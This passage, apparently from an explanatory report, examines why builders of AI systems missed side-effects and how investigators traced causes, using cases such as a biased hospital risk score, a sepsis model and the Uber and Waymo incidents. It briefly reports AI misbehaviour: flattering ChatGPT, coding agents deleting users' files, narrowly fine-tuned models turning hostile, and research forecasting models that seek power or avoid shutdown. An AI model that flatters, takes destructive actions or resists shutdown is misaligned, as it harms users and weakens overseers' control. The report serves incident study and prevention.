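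Early publication would have helped Claude Code's users, who waited seven weeks in 2026 for an explanation. But it is also risky, because people tend to remember the first explanation. Sottiaux's account of the Codex deletions was quick and useful, yet Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed his "most commonly" to "almost always", which makes Lemos's database easier to overlook. A preliminary report would be safer if it listed the cases its explanation does not fit. OpenAI does warn that its six reports are individual cases and should not be used to estimate how often its models behave this way.

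## Why the builders did not foresee these effects

The founder of PocketOS did not know that his access token could delete storage volumes, but he could have found out by trying it on an empty volume. In most of the eight cases, someone could have run a fairly simple check before the harm occurred, and in several, a staff member had already noticed a problem.

| Case | What the builders knew or could have checked | Verdict |
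|---|---|---|
| Hospital risk score | The company's own records could show how ill patients with equal scores were | Knowable, untested |
| Sepsis warning | Epic could have counted only scores from before treatment | Knowable, untested |
| Facebook's feed | An employee warned that the emoji weights could favour abuse; short tests could not show how political parties would respond | Warning set aside; slow effects hard to test |
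| Flattering ChatGPT | Some testers thought the model felt off; no launch test measured sycophancy | Noticed and overruled |
| Goblins | Nobody had a reason to count the word at first; staff saw it again while testing GPT-5.5 | Unforeseeable in detail, later noticed |
| Claude's worse answers | No test caught the bug in sessions idle for over an hour; tests did show a small loss from lower effort | Faults untested; lower effort a deliberate choice |
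| Narrow fine-tuning | Specialists reportedly failed to predict the result | Unforeseen, but cheap to test |
| Agents' deletions | OpenAI had seen earlier models attempt destructive actions | Kind of damage known, particular route untested |

Only the fine-tuning result was nearly impossible to foresee, because nobody had a theory that predicted it, but finding it took only 6,000 training examples and a list of questions. The overuse of "goblin" was partly foreseeable. Nobody could have guessed the word, but a team that rewards a playful style can expect some playful phrase to become too common. The team can identify the phrase with a program that compares how often every word appears before and after training.

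These verdicts are easier to reach in hindsight. A company could always run more tests before a launch, and the testers' unease about ChatGPT's April update looks like a good warning partly because the update went wrong. Suppose OpenAI tested 100 versions, 10 of them bad, and testers felt uneasy about 8 of the bad versions and 30 of the good ones. Their unease would be right in 8 of 38 cases, or 21%. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to calculate how reliable its testers' unease is.

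CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, argues that companies excuse themselves by saying they can't anticipate every side-effect, and then don't look for any. The hospital risk score supports this criticism, because a single comparison of patients' scores with how ill they were would have revealed the disparity.

### Ignorance, error and interest

The sociologist Robert Merton studied unforeseen effects long before machine learning, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He lists ignorance, error and immediate interest among their sources. By immediate interest, he means that people can want the intended result so much that they ignore other effects.

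The fine-tuning result is a case of ignorance. In Merton's account, a common kind of error is to rely on a habit that worked before without checking that it suits the new situation. One such habit was checking hospital risk scores against cost, which suits an insurer planning its budget but is a poor test for a hospital choosing whom to help.

The companies' own interests matter most in the cases where people had some warning. Facebook wanted to stop the decline in comments, and OpenAI had a version of ChatGPT that brought users back more often. A better forecast might have changed little, because the people in charge gave more weight to these goals. Those companies needed someone with the authority to stop a launch.

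Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes David Collingridge's argument, from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), that people can control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups with an interest in the technology form and obstruct later attempts to control it.

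This dilemma applies to software too, because the habits and contracts that form around a model are harder to change than the model itself. OpenAI replaced the flattering model in about a day, but protests kept GPT-4o available for six months after OpenAI had planned to retire it, and more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model three years after its replacement came out.

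According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge held that people can avoid big mistakes without predicting the future in detail, by learning from similar decisions even when they know little about the new technology itself. OpenAI could have done this in 2025, because earlier research had warned of sycophancy.

### What is peculiar to machine learning

Some of the problems in these cases also occur in other software. Anthropic's caching bug, Railway's missing delay on deletions, and the decision to give an access token more power than it needed would have been mistakes in any program.

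Side-effects are also hard to foresee because a model's behaviors are entangled, so changing one can change others. Programmers can usually look up which parts of an ordinary program depend on the part they are changing. No comparable record exists for a model's weights, so a team that tests only the behavior it meant to change can miss a side-effect.

Shortcuts and underspecification also make a good test result less reassuring for machine learning systems than for other software. A flaw can improve the result, as it did for the X-ray models and for ChatGPT in its A/B test. More testing of the same kind then makes the builders more confident without revealing the flaw.

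A company can run identical copies of a model for everyone who asks, whereas one bad doctor sees a limited number of patients. With so many uses, behaviour too rare to appear in any test can occur every day.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Suppose a model does something harmful once in every million queries, and its developer runs 10,000 tests that resemble real use. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

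1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. Yet in a billion real queries the behaviour will occur about 1,000 times. The developer would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing a single case.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which is the highest failure rate still plausible at the usual 95% level after *n* tests without a failure.

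| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Cases possible in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |

To bring the last column down to one, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure, more than the billion queries it wants to make safe. The table also understates the risk, because its figures are correct only if the tests are a random sample of real use and someone recognises every failure.

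### Forecasting from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to get more information from each test. An ordinary test records only whether one answer was bad. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, instead measure the probability that a given query will produce a bad answer, which they call the query's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query. If the bad answer is one specific sentence, they can calculate it directly from the model's word probabilities.

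Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. To forecast how high these will go, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in their test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. If the line holds, −ln *p* for the worst query shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries.

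In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If *p* is that chance, −ln *p* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or 0.75 times its earlier value. The forecast multiplies −ln *p* by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | −ln *p* of the worst query | Chance of a dangerous answer |
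|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

The developer has seen no query with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the unwanted output, but can expect one of the first 100,000 queries to produce it about once in 50 attempts.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% outside the tenfold range missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3,000-fold.

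Those figures mostly concern the probability of one exact sentence, which is often tiny. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Underestimating risk gives a developer false confidence, and the method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

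Jones and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to forecast which system prompts would make a model seek power or avoid being switched off. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but the researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended use.

The forecasts assume that real users' questions are of the same kinds as the test questions, but people who want to misuse a model adapt to its defences. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries requires six. The developer must also know in advance which behaviour to look for and have an automatic way to recognise it.

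The method might have helped OpenAI before the Codex deletions, since a program can easily detect when a personal folder disappears. It would have helped little in most of the other cases, where the effects were common but the builders had not measured them.

### Do tools help people anticipate harm?

Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, call a failure of imagination a key obstacle to anticipating risks. Many organisations try to overcome it by having developers fill in forms about who might use a system and how it could hurt those people. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an abundance of these forms, but few researchers have tested whether they work. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, teams completed one of three prominent forms for an imaginary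 video chatbot. The study concludes that such forms can help people imagine and reduce harms.

Newer tools use a language model to suggest possible harms. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that takes a description of a planned system and writes examples of how it could harm people, covering combinations of common AI failures and the groups they might affect. Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024), in *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*, criticize the paper for giving little detail about how the tool works internally, and build their own version of part of the process.

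*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that appears beside the window where a developer writes a prompt. It shows news reports of related incidents and suggests uses, affected people and harms. In the full version, users can edit and extend these suggestions in a branching diagram.

The researchers tested Farsight on 42 Google employees. Each person first listed possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then used one of three aids to consider a program that detects toxic text, and finally listed harms of an article summariser without help. Those who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who had used a lighter version listed 3.0 more. A written guide based on existing resources made almost no difference (−0.1).

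Before using Farsight, most people started the task by thinking of ways the program could fail. Afterwards, more of them started from who would use it and considered people affected indirectly, or harms that could occur even if the program worked. This change is useful because Facebook's ranking formula and the hospital risk score both did harm while working as designed.

But a longer list is not necessarily a better forecast. Seven raters, four of whom had co-written the paper, judged how likely and how severe the harms were. The average ratings did not change significantly, but the raters barely agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ratings this noisy could easily hide a real improvement or decline. The participants also made their second list in the same session, so the study cannot show whether the effect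 lasts.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that compares a new product with 2,034 recorded incidents and picks out those most likely to be relevant, using features such as the type of technology and who uses it. The paper also describes BLIP, which collects undesirable consequences of digital technology from online articles so that researchers can look beyond the ones they already know.

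RiskLens beat a generic alternative in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 91.4% after the researchers added features suggested by a study with 21 participants. A language model judged the comparisons, and people checked a sample. Another model, GPT-4o, had supplied the relevance scores used to train the tool. The results therefore show that language models rate its suggestions as relevant, but they don't show that the suggested harms later happened.

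Tang and colleagues have data that could support a stronger test. Their first collection contains 9,688 products and ends in October 2024, while 1,688 of their incidents were added later. They could use the tool to predict harms from the first collection alone, then check which products appear in the later incidents and whether the predictions matched. Products that never appear would count as false alarms, though some may have caused harm that nobody reported.

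### Are developers' preferences to blame?

Builders may also miss problems because their preferences differ from those of the people who use their systems. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) attributes 74% of the mismatches behind workplace incidents to developers' preferences.

The researchers used a GPT-5 model to identify workplace incidents in a public database and the job tasks involved. They then used it to assess, from news reports, whether the system had shown an unwanted trait, such as being imaginative when it should have been practical, and whether the incident would have happened without that trait. Separately, they surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers on which traits they would want in a system for each task. The researchers counted a mismatch when workers wanted the opposite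 of the trait the system had shown, and attributed it to developers when the surveyed developers preferred the unwanted trait.

These developers had not built the systems in the incidents. The 74% figure therefore depends on the assumptions that the real builders wanted what other developers say they would want, and that the real builders got what they wanted. The second assumption could be wrong, because a company may release an inaccurate system even if every engineer on the team wanted an accurate one.

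The model's judgments are a further weakness. Two researchers reviewed its answers for 100 incidents and agreed with nearly all of them (0.90 on the scale described above). But they were checking answers the model had already given, using the same news reports. Such reports seldom include what a design team intended, let alone what would have happened with a different design. The high agreement shows that the model's reading of the reports was close to the researchers' reading, but both may have been wrong about the cause.

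The most common mismatch, found in 58.8% of the task records, was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one. Almost any wrong answer could be called imprecise, and an incident caused by a wrong answer would not have happened if the answer had been right, so asking about causes in these cases mostly restates that the system failed. The paper also assigns 293 of 378 mismatches to developers, which is 77.5%, but reports the share as 73.6%.

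In the survey, the developers put more weight on speed and simplicity, while the workers wanted precision and, in human resources, decisions they could explain. A company could find such differences before writing any code by asking the people who will use the system.

### Better foresight or faster correction

Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, argue that some AI projects are doomed before development starts because the task needs better performance than a model can realistically achieve. For example, a moderately accurate transcript is good enough for a voicemail but not for a court case. After reviewing 774 examples of AI systems, including 261 cases of harm, they drew up seven charts to help teams spot such projects early.

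The researchers include recommending treatment for septic shock among the tasks that demand near-perfect performance, so their approach would probably have raised doubts about a sepsis warning. But it would not have revealed that Epic's model might be relying on doctors' own suspicions. They have tried the charts on only six cases so far, and a method derived from known failures can be expected to explain similar ones. Nobody has shown how often it would reject a project that would have succeeded.

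Builders can instead accept that they will miss things, release a system gradually and correct it quickly. Collingridge gave similar advice: Genus and Stirling explain that he favoured technologies whose mistakes people can find and repair quickly and cheaply. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions fits that description.

Gradual release also helps reveal rare behaviour. If a company sends 1% of a billion queries to a new model, the model answers ten million, and a one-in-a-million failure should occur about ten times. Running 10,000 tests would probably miss it. However, someone still has to recognise the failures, and the people who encounter them bear the consequences.

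Trying a system on users and fixing the problems that appear works badly when the company measures the wrong thing, as in OpenAI's A/B test, or when an effect appears only after everyone has the new system, as with the posts that political parties wrote for Facebook's feed. It also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Patients to whom the hospital did not offer extra care could not know that a score had ranked them too low, so they could not have prompted a correction by complaining.

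Fixing the goblins quickly once they appeared was reasonable because users could see them and they did little damage. The hospital score needed testing beforehand, and fast correction could not have replaced that. Foresight therefore helps builders most when the people affected cannot see the harm or nobody can undo it. Builders can often recognise those situations without predicting exactly what will go wrong.

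## How the causes were found and how certain they are

Tracing a side-effect usually takes six steps. Somebody notices a change, finds where and when it is strongest, reproduces it, removes suspected causes one at a time, explains the mechanism, and checks that the repair works. Few of the investigations in the eight cases completed all six steps, and some companies repaired the system before anyone established the cause.

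People outside the development team often noticed the problem first. Users complained about flattery from ChatGPT and worse answers from Claude, BuzzFeed's chief executive wrote to Facebook, and university researchers found the bias in the hospital risk score. Automated monitors also miss problems in generative AI cloud services, where people reported 38.3% of incidents, according to an analysis cited in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

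Investigators mostly compare groups to find where an effect is strongest. The groups might be patients with equal scores, ChatGPT users with different personalities, or requests that reached different servers. A good comparison narrows down the possible causes, but confirming one requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the suspected cause.

Every investigation produced some explanation of the mechanism, so the table omits that step. Investigations of the same case have separate rows when their evidence differs.

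| Case | Reproduced | Suspects removed one at a time | Repair checked | Claim that rests on an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital risk score | Yes, on national data | Yes, the target | Yes, on past records | Predicting cost instead of illness lowered Black patients' share of places |
| Sepsis warning | Yes, at several hospitals | No | Partly; Epic changed several things at once | None |
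| X-ray models | Yes | Yes, the pneumonia rates | Only in the laboratory | Unequal pneumonia rates between hospitals inflated the test score |
| Facebook's feed | In the feed, but not in what parties post | Rarely | In the short term | The 2020 changes to the weights reduced misinformation in the feed |
| Flattering ChatGPT | Yes, by ordinary users | No published test | Partly; the restored version flattered too | The April update made the flattery worse |
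| Goblins | Yes, by counting words | No published test | No published figures | Offering the Nerdy personality raised the number of mentions |
| Claude, 2025 | Yes, for the compiler bug | Partly | No published figures | The same short program failed on one kind of chip and worked on another |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Yes, after a delay | Yes, lines of the system prompt | No published figures | An instruction to be brief lowered one test result by 3% |
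| Narrow fine-tuning | Yes, by several teams | Yes, parts of the training data | Partly; some remedies hide the problem | Insecure code made models hostile when users had not asked for it, but not when they wanted it for teaching |
| Agents' deletions | No published attempt | No | No published test | None |

The best-tested explanations concern models that researchers could afford to train several times. OpenAI may have seen little reason to pay for such tests of the flattering update after withdrawing it. A "no" in the table therefore means only that nobody outside the company has seen the explanation tested, and the explanation may still be correct.

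Even a sound intervention may cover only part of what people want to know. Facebook's tests of new weights measured changes in the feed but not in political campaigns. Anthropic's test of the brevity instruction can't explain users' complaints from March, because the company didn't introduce the instruction until April.

Companies seldom publish figures on whether a fix worked. Even a successful fix leaves the cause uncertain if it changed two things at once, as OpenAI's fix for the goblins did.

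### Telling a fault from a change in the world

None of the investigations had a systematic way to tell whether the system or its environment had changed. They therefore left open how much of the pattern in the Claude Code logs was due to the user's own work, and how much of the sepsis model's poor performance at Michigan was due to differences in patients.

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. Suppose that 20% of subscribers normally play nothing and half of these cancel, while 10% of active listeners cancel. One week, the records show that 50% of subscribers played nothing. Either many people have stopped listening, or the program that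 joins accounts to listening records has failed for some accounts and filled in zeros.

| | Normal week | People stop listening | The join fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as playing nothing | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Really playing nothing | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Cancellations the model predicts | 18% | 30% | 30% |
| Cancellations that follow | 18% | 30% | 18% |

In the last two columns, the model receives the same data and makes the same predictions, but they are right in one column and far too high in the other. The company should try to win its customers back if the predictions are right, and repair the join if they are too high. The actual cancellations would show which is the case, but the company may learn of them too late to help.

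*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies draw a map of causes in advance. In the streaming example, arrows would run from people's real listening to the raw logs, from the logs to the activity figures, and from those to the prediction and the decision to offer a discount. The map also includes conditions that affect each step, such as whether a job finished and which version of the model is running. When the predictions shift, the team works backwards along the arrows to find which subsystem changed, then which component within it, and finally whether an outside event could explain the shift.

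| What the team checks | Software fault | Bad data | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw listening logs | Same | Same | Fewer songs |
| Activity figures given to the model | Same | More zeros | More zeros |
| Predictions | Different | Different | Different |
| Further evidence | A new model version went live by mistake | The join failed | An outage kept people from listening |

A failed join is also a software failure, but it reaches the model as bad data, and a different team usually has to repair it.

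The map makes it possible to calculate how much each part contributed. Let *a* be a subscriber's real activity, *r* the recorded activity and *s* the model's score. If each depends only on the one before it,

P(*a*, *r*, *s*) = P(*a*) × P(*r* | *a*) × P(*s* | *r*)

The three factors describe people's behaviour, the data pipeline and the model. If the combined probabilities shift, at least one factor must have changed. An analyst can replace last week's version of one factor with this week's, keep the others as they were, and calculate how much of the shift that change produces.

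Suppose the share of subscribers who really play nothing rises from 20% to 30%, and the join also fails for a fifth of active listeners, so that they appear to play nothing. The records then show 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 44% playing nothing, a rise of 24 points. The change in behaviour alone would have added 10 points, and the failed join alone 16. These add up to 26, 2 more than the recorded rise, because some of the people whose records the join would have lost had stopped listening anyway. The Shapley method, which averages each cause's contribution over the possible orders of adding the causes, assigns 9 points to behaviour and 15 to the join.

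The calculation depends on the accuracy of the map, and a missing arrow can lead to the wrong cause being identified. The calculation can also fail to identify any cause. If people's activity seems to have fallen and no known event explains it, the cause may still be an unrecorded fault. The 2025 paper sets out the method and a plan for evaluating it, but reports no tests on a working system.

The 2026 paper reports experiments showing how much a wrong assumption about the source of a shift can distort estimates of a model's performance. The researchers created three shifts in real subscription data by overrepresenting less active users, setting the activity figures to zero in a random half of the records, or doing both. They then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, without using the current outcomes. One method gives extra weight to past customers who resemble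 the current ones, which is correct if behaviour has changed. Another alters past customers' recorded activity but keeps their outcomes, which is correct if only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What had changed | Assuming no change | Assuming behaviour changed | Assuming recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
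| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true, but did worse than assuming no change when its assumption was false or when both things had changed. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduced the two changes together, which generally improved the estimates. They knew what had gone wrong because they had created the faults themselves. A company could use their method only if its records showed that the join had failed.

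### How engineers look for causes in practice

Most teams still trace faults by hand. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) is based on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Participants described incidents they had dealt with and how they had found the causes. Data faults were the most common kind and came up in six of the seven groups.

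Five groups had no overall diagram of how data moved through their systems. One participant described "a pretty busy two weeks figuring out what happened" after a configuration change passed through several stages and caused a rise in false alarms. Another team took a few months to discover that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data. Two groups had software that drew such diagrams automatically, and a team in one of those groups quickly found the filter that had shrunk its sample. Useful records often existed but were kept separate from the alerts. One company tracked every version of its configuration but had no automatic check for whether a new version had arrived just before the predictions changed.

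The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn, online communities and their own contacts, so the study is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a larger survey of 91 practitioners, found that monitoring tools were hard to set up and that frequent alerts wore people out, so more alerts would not necessarily help. One team in the focus groups reduced its false alarms by reacting only when several signals changed together.

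*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 from outside academic publishing, many of them tool makers' websites. The most commonly reported difficulty was isolating a root cause among connected components (31 sources), followed by gaps in skills and organisation (30). People still do most of the investigating, although software now does most of the detection and alerting. No source described monitoring that covered an entire system. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine included a test in live use.

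The figure of 31 is the number of sources that mention the difficulty, not the number of engineers who have met it. About two-thirds of the review's mentions of challenges (174 of 260) come from sources that present an approach or tool, and their writers have a reason to emphasise problems they claim to solve. But the focus groups describe the same difficulty, so tool makers probably did not invent it.

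Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents from systems in which several AI components work together, such as a language model that answers questions using documents from a search program. Of the incidents, 97 came from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. The researchers sorted the incidents by where each failure began.

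| Where the failure began | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search for documents | 38 | An outdated index |
| Text generation | 31 | Invented answers based on poor documents |
| Outside tools | 29 | A slow service that delays everything else |
| Coordination of the components | 28 | Endless repeated attempts |
| Data passed between components | 24 | Mismatched text encodings |

In 51% of the incidents, the system passed its health checks while producing wrong results. Engineers took an average of 4.2 days to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one case, a scheduled job changed the program that turns documents into numbers for searching, but not the one that does the same for users' questions. The search still returned documents, but most had little relevance, and the model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained.

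Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented root cause, so their collection can't show how often engineers fail to find one. The company reports came from a few organisations, and the open-source ones mostly concern two popular projects. Each incident's category also depends on how far back someone traced the failure. If engineers blamed the language model for a bad answer and never checked the search results, the incident would count as a generation failure even if the search caused it.

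Developers who build on another company's model are even further from the cause of a failure. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 such developers and surveyed 86. Most knew about the ways AI can fail, but they didn't take precautions systematically, especially when choosing a model, and poor documentation made this harder.

### What outsiders can learn from incident databases

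The founders of the AI Incident Database were inspired by aviation, where specialist investigators publish detailed findings that the whole industry can use. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 media reports in the database. They accept the criticism that press coverage generally lacks the technical detail developers would need to avoid the same mistake. The database began recording companies' responses in 2023, but only 5.8% of incidents added since then have one.

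Richards and colleagues argue that the database is still useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react to a failure. It is poorly suited to counting technical causes, because the count would largely repeat what journalists had been told or had guessed. Carl Macrae, a researcher they mention, could learn far more about one incident, the first pedestrian death in a crash with an autonomous vehicle, because official investigators had examined it. Using public reports, he identified 24 sources of risk, some technical and others organisational or cultural.

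### What investigators found after the Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, to investigate transport accidents and determine their probable causes. The law also keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages, which separates the search for causes from deciding who should pay. To investigate the Tempe crash, the NTSB had data recorded by the driving system and video of the operator behind the wheel.

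According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour and detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her. At that speed, a car covers roughly 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, but braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it can stop in about 30 metres. The car could therefore have stopped in time if the software had recognised the danger at once.

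The car's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. *Blind Spot*, an article about the crash, explains that the software restarted its tracking each time it reclassified her, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. It classified her as a stationary object 1.5 seconds before the crash and planned to steer around her. Moments later, it reclassified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan.

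By then, only emergency braking could have helped. *Blind Spot* reports that Uber's developers had disabled emergency steering and braking because both behaved erratically. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. The software began to slow the car gradually and alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, but she had been looking down at her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two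 to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The evidence for the sequence of events is strong because most of it comes from recordings made at the time. Claims about what would have prevented the crash are less certain. Fortune reports that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own account, and engineers who revise software after a fatal crash will make sure it can handle that crash. The claim is much weaker evidence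 of how the software would respond to someone crossing in another unusual way.

### Whether Waymo's first repair held

A more recent investigation shows how hard it can be to confirm a repair. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the agency opened an inquiry after a media report that a driverless Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta in September 2025. Waymo updated its software by November and in December announced a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

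The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped in Austin on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

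School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates the investigators' findings. The NTSB's preliminary report states that the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. The assistant's answer was clearly wrong, but the software had stopped correctly and then let that one answer override the decision to stop. Investigators might find fault with the assistant's training, the picture on the assistant's screen, or a design that lets one person make this decision.

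Another Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370, and the NTSB added the incident to its investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety specialist Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In autumn 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the recall had worked. The agency said that "a majority of incidents" happened after the date of the repair (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

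The incidents in January and March show that the first repair did not fully solve the problem. The agency's majority is weaker evidence that the repair had no effect, because schools were watching more closely by then and Waymo's cars may have been meeting more buses. Waymo's statement is also hard to interpret, because a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation, and the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A fair test would compare the share of encounters with stopped buses in which the cars broke the law, before and after each update. Waymo is in the best position to supply those figures.

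### What European law will require

Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Sidhu and colleagues explain that these incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies will have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other incidents.

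The article also requires the company to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, the company must not change the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects evidence that a hurried repair could destroy, such as the exact version of a model and its settings. The article does not require the company to publish its findings, so outsiders may learn little.

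The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 73 will therefore probably have little effect before those dates. Its definition also leaves out near misses, such as a car illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone, although aviation investigators learn a great deal from near misses.

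### Is there always a root cause?

Critics of the term "root cause" object that it suggests a single origin when several conditions were each necessary. The Uber crash supports this objection, since correct classification, emergency braking or an attentive operator would each probably have prevented the death or made it less likely. Someone who reads only the NTSB's first-named cause could mistake the crash for an ordinary case of a distracted driver. People can also choose a root cause that suits their interests, as when PocketOS and its hosting company each pointed to a failure by the other.

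The term "root cause" is still useful when one fault is enough to produce the effect and one repair removes it. Looking for a root cause also encourages engineers to keep investigating after a workaround, such as Anthropic's for the compiler bug, has made the symptom disappear.

When several conditions combine to cause harm, it is useful to estimate how much each possible repair would reduce the danger. Suppose that a car's software misjudges one pedestrian in 10,000 and that its operator is looking away 30% of the time. If the two are independent, both happen for 3 pedestrians in 100,000. Halving either the software's error rate or the time the operator spends looking away should reduce this to 1.5.

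But the two conditions may not be independent. If better software makes operators more complacent and they look away 50% of the time, the figure falls only from 3 to 2.5. Halving the software's errors would then reduce the danger by only a sixth, and an investigation that blamed the software alone would not have led anyone to check the operators.
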